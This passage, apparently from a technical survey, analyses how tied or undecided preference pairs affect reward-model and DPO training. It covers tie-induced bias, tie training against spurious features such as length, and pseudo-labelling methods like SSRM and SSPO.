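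If every gap were off by the same factor, changing $\beta$ would fix the problem. For example, random winners halve every gap in the Davidson column above, and halving $\beta$ cancels this exactly. A team that tunes $\beta$ may well make this correction without knowing it.

Changing $\beta$ can't correct a distortion that varies between kinds of comparison. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators called a tie in 13.8% of judgements on overall quality, 42.7% on relevance and 94.6% on safety.

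If a pair had those tie rates and everyone who saw a difference preferred the same answer, assigning random winners to the ties would produce a learned gap of 2.60 for overall quality but only 0.11 for safety. If a pipeline trained one reward model on each question and added the two rewards, safety would have almost no influence. This example is extreme, since most of the safety ties probably come from pairs in which neither answer is harmful, and people would presumably call fewer ties when one answer is harmful.

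Distorted gaps may also be inconsistent with one another. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's must be 2 higher than C's. After a pipeline discards Rao-Kupper ties, the remaining data implies gaps of 1.47, 1.47 and 2.80. No reward function can fit all three, because the first two add up to 2.94. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when a Bradley-Terry reward can represent a given set of choice probabilities. When it can't, the model learns a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

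### The bias theorem and its correction

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu analyse forced choice on the assumption that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and pick at random when they have no preference. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model then learns the gap

$$f(d) = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the true gap and $\nu$ the tie parameter. The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned gap is too small but still favours the right answer. The error can't exceed

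$$\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$$

This limit is 0.51 when the tie parameter is 3 and 0.96 when it is 5, but only 0.09 when it is 1.53, the value that Chatbot Arena's tie rate suggests. The theorem therefore describes a serious problem only where ties are very common. It also assumes that a single reward function can fit every pair, but the example with three answers shows that this isn't generally possible.

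The limit on the error also depends on the Rao-Kupper model. Under Davidson's model with a tie parameter of 1, picking a winner at random for each tie halves every reward gap, so the error grows without limit as the true gap grows.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction for datasets that have no recorded ties. At each training step, their algorithm takes the model's current gap $g$, solves $f(d) = g$ for $d$, and uses $d$ in place of $g$ in the ordinary loss.

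This appears to correct in the wrong direction. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the tie parameter is 3. Training on forced choices moves the number inside the ordinary loss to 0.77, whatever that number represents. In the algorithm, it represents $d$, so the shrinkage is applied twice and the model's own gap ends up at $f(0.77)$, or 0.58. Putting $f(g)$ into the loss would work better, since $f(g) = 0.77$ gives the true gap of 1, and it wouldn't require solving an equation.

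### The experiments

Liu, Ge and Zhu first ran a simulation with a known reward function. They generated judgements from the Rao-Kupper model, then trained one reward model with a tie outcome and another with the ordinary loss and random winners for the ties. Including a tie outcome reduced the average error in the reward gap by 0.021, 0.024 and 0.035 at tie parameters of 2, 5 and 10. This confirms the direction of the bias when the tie loss matches the model that generated the judgements. The reductions are small compared with the bias's theoretical limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, perhaps because most of the simulated gaps were small.

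The next experiment applied the correction to DPO on HH-RLHF, using Pythia-160M, a model too small to write sensible answers. It measured how often the trained model ranked the answer labeled as preferred above the other in test pairs.

| Tie parameter in the correction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

Removing the bias can't explain this improvement, because by the paper's theorem the bias changes the size of a gap but never its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. But the algorithm also changes how strongly each pair affects training. Near a gap of zero, a tie parameter of 5 has about the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.8, so a run of ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$ would have been a useful comparison. The improvement could also be due to chance. All four accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, which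 suggests a test set of 240 pairs. If so, the 7-point improvement is only about one and a half standard errors.

With the larger Pythia-2.8B and a tie parameter of 5, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama3-70b and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2-72b-instruct. These win rates exclude comparisons in which the judge found no winner or refused to answer, so the corrected model's lead was smaller as a share of all comparisons.

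HH-RLHF doesn't record ties, so for the last experiment Liu, Ge and Zhu asked the same two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2.2%). Both counts seem far too low, because Wang and colleagues' reward models gave about a fifth of the pairs in the same dataset a reward gap near zero. Language models can also report too many ties. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) found that some older models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, called a tie about 90% of the time or more when the prompt allowed it.

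Liu, Ge and Zhu then trained Pythia-2.8B on datasets with different proportions of these ties, using either ordinary DPO or DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the proportion of ties increased, and its win rate was well above 50% when the dataset contained only ties. They conclude that including ties improves the reward model.

When the training data contains only ties, DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss never changes the model, as with half labels, so the ties-only experiment compared the starting model with one trained on forced winners. The result shows that training on forced winners was worse than no preference training, but not whether the Rao-Kupper loss is better than discarding ties or using half labels.

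### Whether people pick at random when forced

The bias theorem assumes that forced choices between tied answers are coin flips, and some of them probably are. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people pairs of grapefruit juice samples. In half of the pairs, the two samples were identical. Only 24% of the American responses and 9% of the Japanese ones to identical pairs were "no preference". In the rest, participants picked a favourite even though they didn't have to.

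A tie button therefore doesn't eliminate random picks. Suppose annotators who see no difference press "tie" only 24% of the time and otherwise pick at random. In the Rao-Kupper example, discarding the recorded ties would then give a gap of 0.86 instead of 1.47, close to the 0.77 that results from choosing the winner of every tie at random.

Repeated judgements can help identify random choices, since a person who picks at random will repeat a choice only half the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and their slight preferences were the least consistent. The sample is small, but it suggests that many weak preferences are close to random.

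People may also favour an answer because of its position. According to *Position biases in sequential location selection*, people who choose among equivalent options usually favour certain places, such as the beginning or end of a menu. The effect seems weaker for pairs of answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but that response might have come from stronger models more often. *Cheems* (2025) found no significant position preference among human annotators. Position bias does little harm if the pipeline shuffles the order, because each answer then benefits equally often and ties still split evenly.

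Shuffling doesn't help if annotators lean towards longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that winners were generally longer than losers across 14 preference datasets. The difference can be tiny, as in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where winners averaged 956 characters and losers 940. Annotators for *Cheems* favoured the longer answer when the lengths differed moderately, but the shorter one when they differed by a lot.

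These figures cover all pairs, not just close ones, and a longer answer may really be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that length is associated with about 66% of the advantage people gave to higher-quality answers, in data where the better answers were also longer.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve language model judges favoured longer answers more often than human annotators did. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may also fall back on superficial features. Instructions can also lead annotators to rely on such features. The annotation rules in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* allow length, fluency and formatting to count only when two answers are otherwise tied. On a form with no tie button, that rule would make those features decide every close pair.

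However, a forced choice can also reveal a real but faint preference. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The Rao-Kupper model predicts this, because a perceived gap below the threshold usually still favours the better answer. If annotators followed that gap when forced to choose, they would pick the better answer in 62% of ties at a true gap of 1, and the reward model would learn the gap correctly. The bias in Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem comes entirely from the assumption that annotators ignore this faint preference.

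The table shows how each kind of behaviour changes a true reward gap of 1. The result for the bias towards longer answers is based on the longer answer winning 70% of ties, which is an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

| How annotators choose in a tie when forced | Ties won by the better answer | Learned gap, Rao-Kupper | Learned gap, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
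| By faint preference | 62% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| By length, better answer longer | 70% | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| By length, worse answer longer | 30% | 0.41 | 0.11 |

When two equally good answers tie half the time, the same lean toward length gives the longer one a reward advantage of 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning then multiplies its odds relative to the shorter one by about 58. Random picks would average out to a gap of zero with enough data, but with this lean, more data only makes the estimate of the length advantage more precise.

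A labelling team could check what its own annotators' forced choices reflect by asking them to pick a winner after each tie and recording both the tie and the pick. If the picks favour the longer answer, they are adding a length bias. If they agree with a specialist's choices more than half the time, they contain a real preference that would be lost if only the ties were recorded.

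## Using ties to reduce reliance on irrelevant features

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even if its annotators care only about quality. Careful answers tend to be both better and longer, so length becomes a spurious feature that helps predict which answer they prefer. A language model tuned with this reward model may then learn to pad its answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models exploit.

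The way a team produces its preference pairs can introduce more irrelevant features. If every winner comes from one model and every loser from another, any consistent difference between the two models' responses predicts the winner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on such pairs with DPO on pairs built using a larger pool of models and a judge. The share of pairs that the trained model ordered correctly differed by about 27% between the two, which the paper interprets as a sign that training on pairs from only two models taught something besides the intended preference.

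Ties can reduce reliance on irrelevant features such as length. If two answers are equally good but one is twice as long, any reward gap between them must come from something other than quality, and training that gap toward zero weakens whatever caused it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026), which also presents a theory of why models learn spurious features.

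### Why a model learns to favour length

The theory assumes that the reward gap is a weighted sum of the differences between the answers' features. With only two features, quality and length, the gap is

$$d = w_q\,\Delta q + w_\ell\,\Delta \ell$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ are the amounts by which answer 1 exceeds answer 2 in quality and length. Training changes the weights $w_q$ and $w_\ell$ but not the features. Ideally, $w_\ell$ would be zero.

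Moya and colleagues also assume that reward gaps stay well below 1, where the logistic function is almost a straight line. This makes it possible to solve for the weights at which training settles. Let $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in quality and length. Scale both features so that their average squared difference is 1, and let $c$ be the average of $\Delta q\,\Delta\ell$, which measures how closely the two go together. For a reward model, the weights then satisfy

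$$w_q + c\,w_\ell = 2m_q, \qquad c\,w_q + w_\ell = 2m_\ell$$

and the solution for length is

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(m_\ell - c\,m_q)}{1-c^2}$$

The term $c\,m_q$ is the extra length that the winners' higher quality would lead us to expect. The length weight is therefore positive only if winners are even longer than that. The table shows the weights when $c$ is 0.5 and $m_q$ is 0.3:

| Average extra length of winners | Quality weight | Length weight |
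|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These equations don't include the number of pairs, so adding more pairs of the same kind estimates the same averages more precisely but leaves the weights settling at the same values. A length weight does little harm until better answers stop being longer. Reinforcement learning can cause that change, because a model rewarded for length will write long answers that are no better.

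*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) shows that, on "generic" data, DPO and RLHF make a model care about every feature that correlates with value in training, even with unlimited data and no mistaken labels. The paper's claim that this happens in general is too strong, because the theorem excludes cases where the effects cancel exactly, as in the middle row of the table. One important excluded case is when annotators choose by quality alone, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the trained model can observe quality perfectly. The effects then always cancel, and enough data brings the length weight to zero.

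Real preference data is unlikely to meet those conditions. Annotators may like long answers. Even if they don't, a model can measure quality only noisily, since checking a proof is much harder than counting its lines. Length then provides some of the missing information, so it gets a positive weight no matter how many pairs there are. Training also usually stops before the weights converge. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers, so the length weight starts rising immediately if preferred answers are longer on average.

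### How a tied pair changes the length weight

Take one tied pair in which the answers are equally good and answer 1 is longer by one unit. The quality difference is 0 and the length difference is 1, so the reward gap equals the length weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5. If the label names the longer answer as the winner, a training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the weight by 0.38. If it names the shorter answer, the step lowers the weight by 0.62. With balanced labels, the average change is −0.12:

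| Length weight before the step | Change if the longer answer wins | Change if the shorter answer wins | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.62 | −0.12 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.62 | −0.38 | +0.12 |

If two tied answers differ in length but not in quality, training on them leaves the quality weight unchanged. It pushes the length weight toward zero, whether that weight is positive or negative, and has no average effect once the weight reaches zero.

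Tied pairs are much more useful for reducing the length weight when the answers differ greatly in length. If answer 1 is longer by three units instead of one, a length weight of 0.5 produces a reward gap of 1.5, and the average change in the weight grows from −0.12 to −0.95. A tie between answers of equal length does not change the length weight.

In a real dataset, the decided pairs partly offset the effect of the ties. In the earlier example with a length weight of 0.13, suppose that ties make up a quarter of the training pairs. If the answers in ties differ in length about as much as those in decided pairs, the length weight falls to 0.09. If their squared length differences are five times as large on average, it falls to 0.04, and the quality weight rises from 0.53 to 0.58, close to the 0.60 that a model without access to length would learn.

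Moya and colleagues derive a general limit. If $s$ is the share of decided pairs and $r$ is the ratio of the squared spurious differences in ties to those in decided pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their original size:

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 5, the fraction is 64% with 10% ties, 38% with 25% ties and 17% with 50% ties. For datasets with several spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition to rule out sets of ties that strengthen one spurious feature while weakening another. That condition would be hard to check on real data.

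Always naming the shorter answer in a tie as the winner can make the model penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does something similar with writing style. It labels each tie against the usual style bias and weights the ties so that the average style difference across the whole dataset is zero when training starts. But the first row of the earlier table also has a zero average, and its length weight is negative. In the example, if a quarter of the data were ties, each tie counted three times and length differences were ordinary, the length weight would go from 0.13 to −0.17. *Style-Debiased DPO* notes that the correlation between facts and style can still affect the weights, and it relies on limiting how far training moves the model. Balanced labels need no such limit, since they stop pushing the length weight once it reaches zero.

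### Tests on linear models, neural networks and a language model

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on linear models with five causal features, which determine quality, and five spurious ones. The learned spurious weights matched the predictions when reward gaps were small, and correcting for the curvature of the logistic function restored the match when the gaps were larger. Adding ties shrank the spurious weights by about as much as the formula predicts. These results confirm the algebra, but the experiment was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

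In another linear test, the spurious features accompanied good answers during training and bad answers afterwards. Accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs. The labels depended only on the causal features, so with unlimited data an unconstrained model should put no weight on the spurious ones. But the test capped the total size of the weights, and under a cap a model may do best by using every feature that predicts the winner. A KL penalty could have a similar effect in practice.

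The next experiment used a small neural network whose inputs were a scrambled mixture of the causal and spurious features. On pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, a network trained without ties was right only about 25% of the time, well below chance, across training sets of 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy on reversed pairs rose to about 70% for the larger training sets, and accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall. Ties had little effect in small training sets, where sampling error mattered more.

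Extra data did not help in this experiment because relying on a spurious feature was the best way to predict the labels. That feature tracked quality almost exactly, whereas the noise in each causal feature was as large as the variation in quality. Real data may have a milder form of the same problem, but nobody knows how mild.

In the last test, Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between two fictional hotels, given descriptions of both and of a traveller's needs. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data.

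Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on decided pairs alone, and then on decided pairs plus ties with randomly assigned winners. "Informative" ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible. In "uninformative" ties, those details differed little.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
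|---|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

(The paper lists the mixing value for this experiment as 0.3, but elsewhere defines that value as the share of decided pairs, so the share of ties is a little uncertain.)

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. The model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, possibly because it still relied slightly on the irrelevant details. Random details add noise that can flip a close comparison, while reversed details shrink every gap consistently but rarely change its sign.

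The result for uninformative ties is harder to explain. The theory predicts that ties with little contrast have little effect, yet they produced 8 of the 9 points of improvement when the correlation was removed and 13 of the 23 points when it was reversed. Some of this improvement could come from having more training data, since the ties were added to the full set of decided pairs. The flat results for the neural network suggest that more decided pairs wouldn't have helped, but running the hotel experiment with the same number of extra decided pairs would test this directly.

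All three tests used synthetic data, and none measured whether a chatbot's answers became less padded or less sycophantic. They also don't rule out that ties worsen performance elsewhere. Chen, Yang and colleagues found lower summarization scores after adding ties to ordinary DPO.

### Finding answers that are really tied

An annotation form with a tie button already collects candidate pairs for this training. Their main advantage is that nobody needs to know which spurious features the model has learned. If tied answers differ in tone, formatting or a property no one has thought of, training on them reduces the model's reliance on that feature. Two equally bad answers work as well as two equally good ones.

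Certifying that two answers are exactly equal is hard, but small random errors seem to matter little. In another linear test, Moya and colleagues used near ties whose answers also differed slightly in the causal features. The average squared difference was 0.1 in each causal feature and 5 in each spurious one. Adding these pairs still reduced the spurious weights sharply and brought the causal weights closer to those of a model trained without the spurious features.

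The quality differences in that test were unrelated to the spurious ones. A biased judge makes errors of a more damaging kind. Suppose a judge treats one extra unit of length as worth 0.3 units of quality. This judge will call a tie when the longer answer is 0.3 units worse, and the reward gap for such a pair is

$$d = -0.3\,w_q + w_\ell$$

Training moves this gap toward zero, where the length weight is 0.3 times the quality weight. The model therefore learns the judge's bias toward length. If the quality weight is 1, these ties reduce the model's reliance on length when the length weight starts at 0.5, but increase it when the length weight starts at 0.1.

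Training on ties can reduce a bias only to the level of bias in whoever labels the ties. A team could use quick judgements for pairs with a preferred answer and slower, more expert judgements for ties. It could also ask specialists to compare a sample of the tied answers again. If the specialists usually prefer the shorter answer, the ties contain a length bias.

Another option is to construct ties by editing an answer. Moya and colleagues suggest changing a known spurious feature, or a list of suspected ones, without changing the answer's content. This is easy when the feature is an irrelevant detail in a hotel description. It is harder when the feature is length, because extra sentences may add useful explanation or bury the main point, and either would break the tie.

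Another proposal is to build tied pairs from answers to other prompts, which requires no list of irrelevant features. For example, two answers about baking bread are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, whatever their length or tone. Such ties are almost certainly real, but the approach assumes that a model that learns to ignore length in irrelevant answers will also ignore it in relevant ones. A linear model has to, because it has only one weight for length, but a language model could learn a separate rule for each case.

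*RRM* (2025), a method by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues for making reward models more robust, used constructed neutral pairs before tie training did. According to Moya and colleagues, RRM adds these pairs without targeting particular features and gives them soft labels, whereas tie training labels ordinary winners and losers in balanced proportions. Both kinds of label have the same average effect on the reward model for a true tie, so the choice of pairs probably matters more than the type of label.

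### Choosing ties under a budget

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out that RRM keeps many of its added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training. They ask which ties a pipeline should keep if it can use only a few hundred.

A tie has no effect on average if the model already gives both answers the same reward. From this, they derive a formula for how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The formula combines the strength and direction of the tie's push on the model, after allowing for how the decided pairs push back. Some ties push in a direction that increases the reliance.

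This calculation requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss, both of which are expensive for a language model. A simpler rule uses only the reward gap $d$ on each tie:

1. Train a model on the decided pairs alone.
2. Use it to calculate the reward gap for every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest gaps, ignoring the sign.
4. Start again from the original model and train on the decided pairs and the selected ties.

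If the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the decided pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with gap $d$ is proportional to $d \tanh(d/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that under this assumption no other rule based only on the gaps has a higher expected benefit, at least while the ties' total weight in training is small.

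They checked the full formula on linear models by adding one tie at a time and training again. The predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and were right about the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties. In larger tests, they compared the simple rule with a random choice from the same pool and measured accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed:

| Test | Result with ties selected by reward gap |
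|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 selected ties matched about 300 random ones |
| Neural network | 500 selected ties beat 1,500 random ones |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, hotels | 92.1% with 500 selected ties, 74.6% with 500 random ones |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, emojis | 68.4% with 500 selected ties, 59.3% with 500 random ones |

The emoji test is closer to real data. It uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and always treats the safe answer as the preferred one. Moya, Matlia and colleagues inserted emojis into both answers, usually putting more in the safe answer during training and fewer in it during the test. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy without emojis. Even with selected ties, the model ranked the unsafe answer higher in almost a third of the reversed pairs. The simple rule did better here than a practical version of the full formula,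 while the two were about equal on hotels.

Selecting ties still requires generating the whole pool and training two models, one to score the ties and another to use them. Selection saves the most when the pool takes little compute to generate and training on all of it would take a lot.

The rule is also riskier on ties that annotators declared. In these tests, the two answers in each tie differed only in their spurious features, so a large reward gap could only come from reliance on those features. When annotators declare the tie, a large gap may instead mean that they missed a real difference. If one of two similar proofs contains an error that the model has already learned to detect, the pair will have a large gap and rank near the top of the list. Training on it as a tie would teach the model to ignore the error. A second, more careful check of the selected pairs would catch many of these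 mistakes, and most teams could do one because there are only a few hundred ties to check.

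## Inferring or supplying the missing winner

A pipeline can also give an undecided pair a winner, after which ordinary reward-model training or DPO works unchanged. Whether it should depends on why the pair has no winner. If nobody judged the pair, one answer may well be better, and a model trained on other pairs can try to predict which. If an annotator declared a tie, naming a winner overrules that judgement, so the pipeline needs evidence that the annotator lacked. If both answers are bad, even a correct choice between them trains the model to favour a bad answer, so the pipeline needs a new answer as the winner.

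### Predicting the winner of a pair that nobody judged

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use pseudo-labels (winners assigned by a model) to stretch a small set of human judgements. Their method, SSRM, works like this:

1. Train a model on the labelled pairs.
2. Use that model to predict the winner of every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep a prediction only if the model gives its chosen winner at least an 80% chance of winning.
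4. Go back to the original language model and train it on the labelled pairs plus the kept ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

If $p$ is the predicted chance that answer 1 wins, the rule in step 3 is to keep the pair when

$$\max(p,\ 1-p) \geq 0.8$$

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, this would require a reward gap of at least $\log 4$, about 1.39, in either direction. SSRM mostly uses a different kind of model, which reads both answers at once and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability of that letter serves as the confidence.

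For the main experiments, He and colleagues combined eight public datasets into a pool of about 700,000 pairs. They gave Gemma-2B the labels of a quarter of the pool and Llama-3-8B the labels of a sixteenth, and hid the rest. They also tried PairRM, a small model that already had preference training, on a separate dataset without using any of its labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two answers:

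| Stage | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| After one round | 55.3% | 79.0% | 68.7% |
| After two rounds | 62.2% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| After three rounds | 62.5% | 84.2% | 70.1% |
| Trained on all the true labels | 65.8% | 86.2% | no figure |

Llama-3-8B reached 83.7% when it trained on a quarter of the true labels and no pseudo-labels. For this model, SSRM therefore helped about as much as having four times as many human labels. Some of the gain may come from longer training, though. The third round used 351,750 pairs, eight times as many as the labelled set, and each round made one pass over its data. He and colleagues avoid repeated passes because they expect overfitting, but a run that repeated the labelled pairs would show how much the pseudo-labels contributed.

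Llama-3-8B's confidence passed the threshold for 8% of its unlabelled pairs in the first round, 38% in the second and 47% in the third, so more than half still had no label at the end.

The better reward model also produced a better language model. He et al. used the Gemma-2B reward model to label data for one round of DPO, once before SSRM and once after. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the tuned model scored 1.76 with the earlier labels and 2.29 with the later ones. Both scores are very low because the tuned model was small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

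These experiments test pseudo-labels in favourable conditions, because the pairs in the main pool already had labels, which He and colleagues hid. A real backlog of unjudged pairs would also contain ties, pairs of bad answers and answers that break off halfway. The results show that a model can recover many preferences people have already expressed, but they do not show what it does with a pair for which no preference exists.

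### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Pseudo-labels were already in use for simulated robots. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on comparisons between short clips of behaviour, using a script with access to the true reward instead of a human judge. The script labelled ties 0.5, but a pseudo-label could only be 0 or 1. SURF kept a prediction as a pseudo-label only if its confidence exceeded 99%, or 99.9% on three of the tasks.

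With a threshold this strict, training on a kept pair changes the model very little, because the slope of the pair's loss is below 0.01. SURF makes such pairs more useful by cropping the clips after it predicts the winner. The model's prediction may be less confident on the cropped clips, so the pseudo-label can still change the model. On one complex manipulation task, SURF reached a success rate of nearly 100% with a few hundred comparisons, while the method it built on reached about 50%. That improvement reflects both the pseudo-labels and the cropping.

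SURF had the script label the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and gave pseudo-labels to pairs on which the model was nearly certain. A team with a limited annotation budget could do the same with human annotators, since their labels help most where the model's own guess is least reliable.

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) assign pseudo-labels to single answers instead of pairs. Their method, SSPO, estimates the reward distributions of known winners and losers and finds the cutoff that best separates them. An unlabelled answer above the cutoff counts as a winner, and one below it counts as a loser. Training begins with the human labels and gradually shifts towards the pseudo-labels, so that early mistakes have less influence.

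They compared SSPO with DPO and SSRM, using 611 or 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback. SSPO also had 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-7B, 611 pairs | Mistral-7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama-3-8B, 611 pairs | Llama-3-8B, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
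| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

SSRM did worse than plain DPO on Mistral-7B and better on Llama-3-8B, so its success on RewardBench doesn't guarantee a better chat model. He et al. warn that a model trained on too few labels will produce poor pseudo-labels, and 611 pairs may be too few.

SSPO's large gains on Mistral-7B may not come from its pseudo-labels either. UltraChat consists of good answers, and imitating them can help without any information about preferences. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the tuned model gives a list of materials and numbered steps for sewing on a button, much like an answer in UltraChat.

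One of their toy experiments raises a similar doubt. The model had to learn to prefer short words to long ones, and SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy with ten labelled pairs, five of which had swapped labels. Labels that are wrong half the time can't show which length is better, so the model must have learned to prefer short words from the unlabelled data or by luck.

### How a pseudo-label turns a tie into a bias

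A hard pseudo-label records the likelier winner of an unjudged pair as certain, while a soft pseudo-label records the labelling model's predicted chance that it wins. For example, the model might give the longer answer in one pair a 53% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, and an answer in another pair a 95% chance, a gap of 2.94. Hard pseudo-labels would record both as certain winners, while soft ones would record 0.53 and 0.95.

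The table shows the slope of the loss on each pair. A negative slope means training widens the gap in favour of the predicted winner. SURF keeps training the model that made the predictions, while SSRM restarts from a model that does not yet favour either answer.

| Pseudo-label | 53% pair, same model | 95% pair, same model | 53% pair, new model | 95% pair, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no threshold | −0.47 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
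| Hard, threshold of 0.8 | discarded | −0.05 | discarded | −0.50 |
| Soft | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.45 |

Hard pseudo-labels without a threshold give the weakest guesses too much influence. If the same model continues training, a pair it labeled with 53% confidence gets nine times the weight of one it labeled with 95% confidence. A new model trained on these labels gets no information about that difference in confidence, because both pairs are recorded as certain wins.

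If the 53% pair is really a tie, its pseudo-label comes entirely from the labelling model's bias. A model with even a slight bias towards length labels the longer answer as the winner in every such tie, so the errors don't average out as they would with random labels. The next model learns a stronger preference for length from these labels and makes more confident predictions. Its labels then strengthen the same error in the model after it, a feedback loop researchers call confirmation bias.

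A threshold of 0.8 prevents this for the 53% pair by discarding it, as a simple filter would have. Discarding the pair also means the tie can't correct the model's preference for one answer, whereas a label of 0.5 would.

The threshold fails when the reward model is confident because of its bias. Suppose every 50 extra words add 0.12 to the reward gap. If two answers are equally good, the model gives the longer one a 53% chance of being preferred with 50 extra words and an 81% chance with 600. The second pair passes the threshold and enters the training data as a win for the longer answer. Training on that label strengthens the bias toward length, whereas training on the pair as a tie would have weakened it.

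PairRM's results in the SSRM experiments look like an example of this. Its average accuracy rose over three rounds, but its accuracy on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute such drops to length, because better answers tend to be longer in the ordinary chat category and simpler in "Chat Hard". PairRM had no human labels in these rounds to correct this, whereas Llama-3-8B had some, and its accuracy on the same category rose from 40.8% to 59.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

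Soft pseudo-labels don't amplify a model's slight preference. With enough data, a new model trained on a label of 0.53 learns a gap of 0.12, the same as the old model's. But if the predictions come from the model in training, soft labels don't change it, as the zero slopes in the table show. Soft labels from a stronger model are more useful because they add new information. He and colleagues used only hard labels, so their results don't show which kind works better.

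Hard labels also make a model more confident. Before SSRM, Gemma-2B was underconfident, meaning its predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied, and three rounds of training brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Training an already overconfident model this way would make its calibration worse.

When an annotator has declared a tie, a label of 0.5 is better than either a hard or a soft pseudo-label. Even a soft label of 0.53 keeps a slight preference for the longer answer. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning against that gap multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 3.3.

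### Language models as judges

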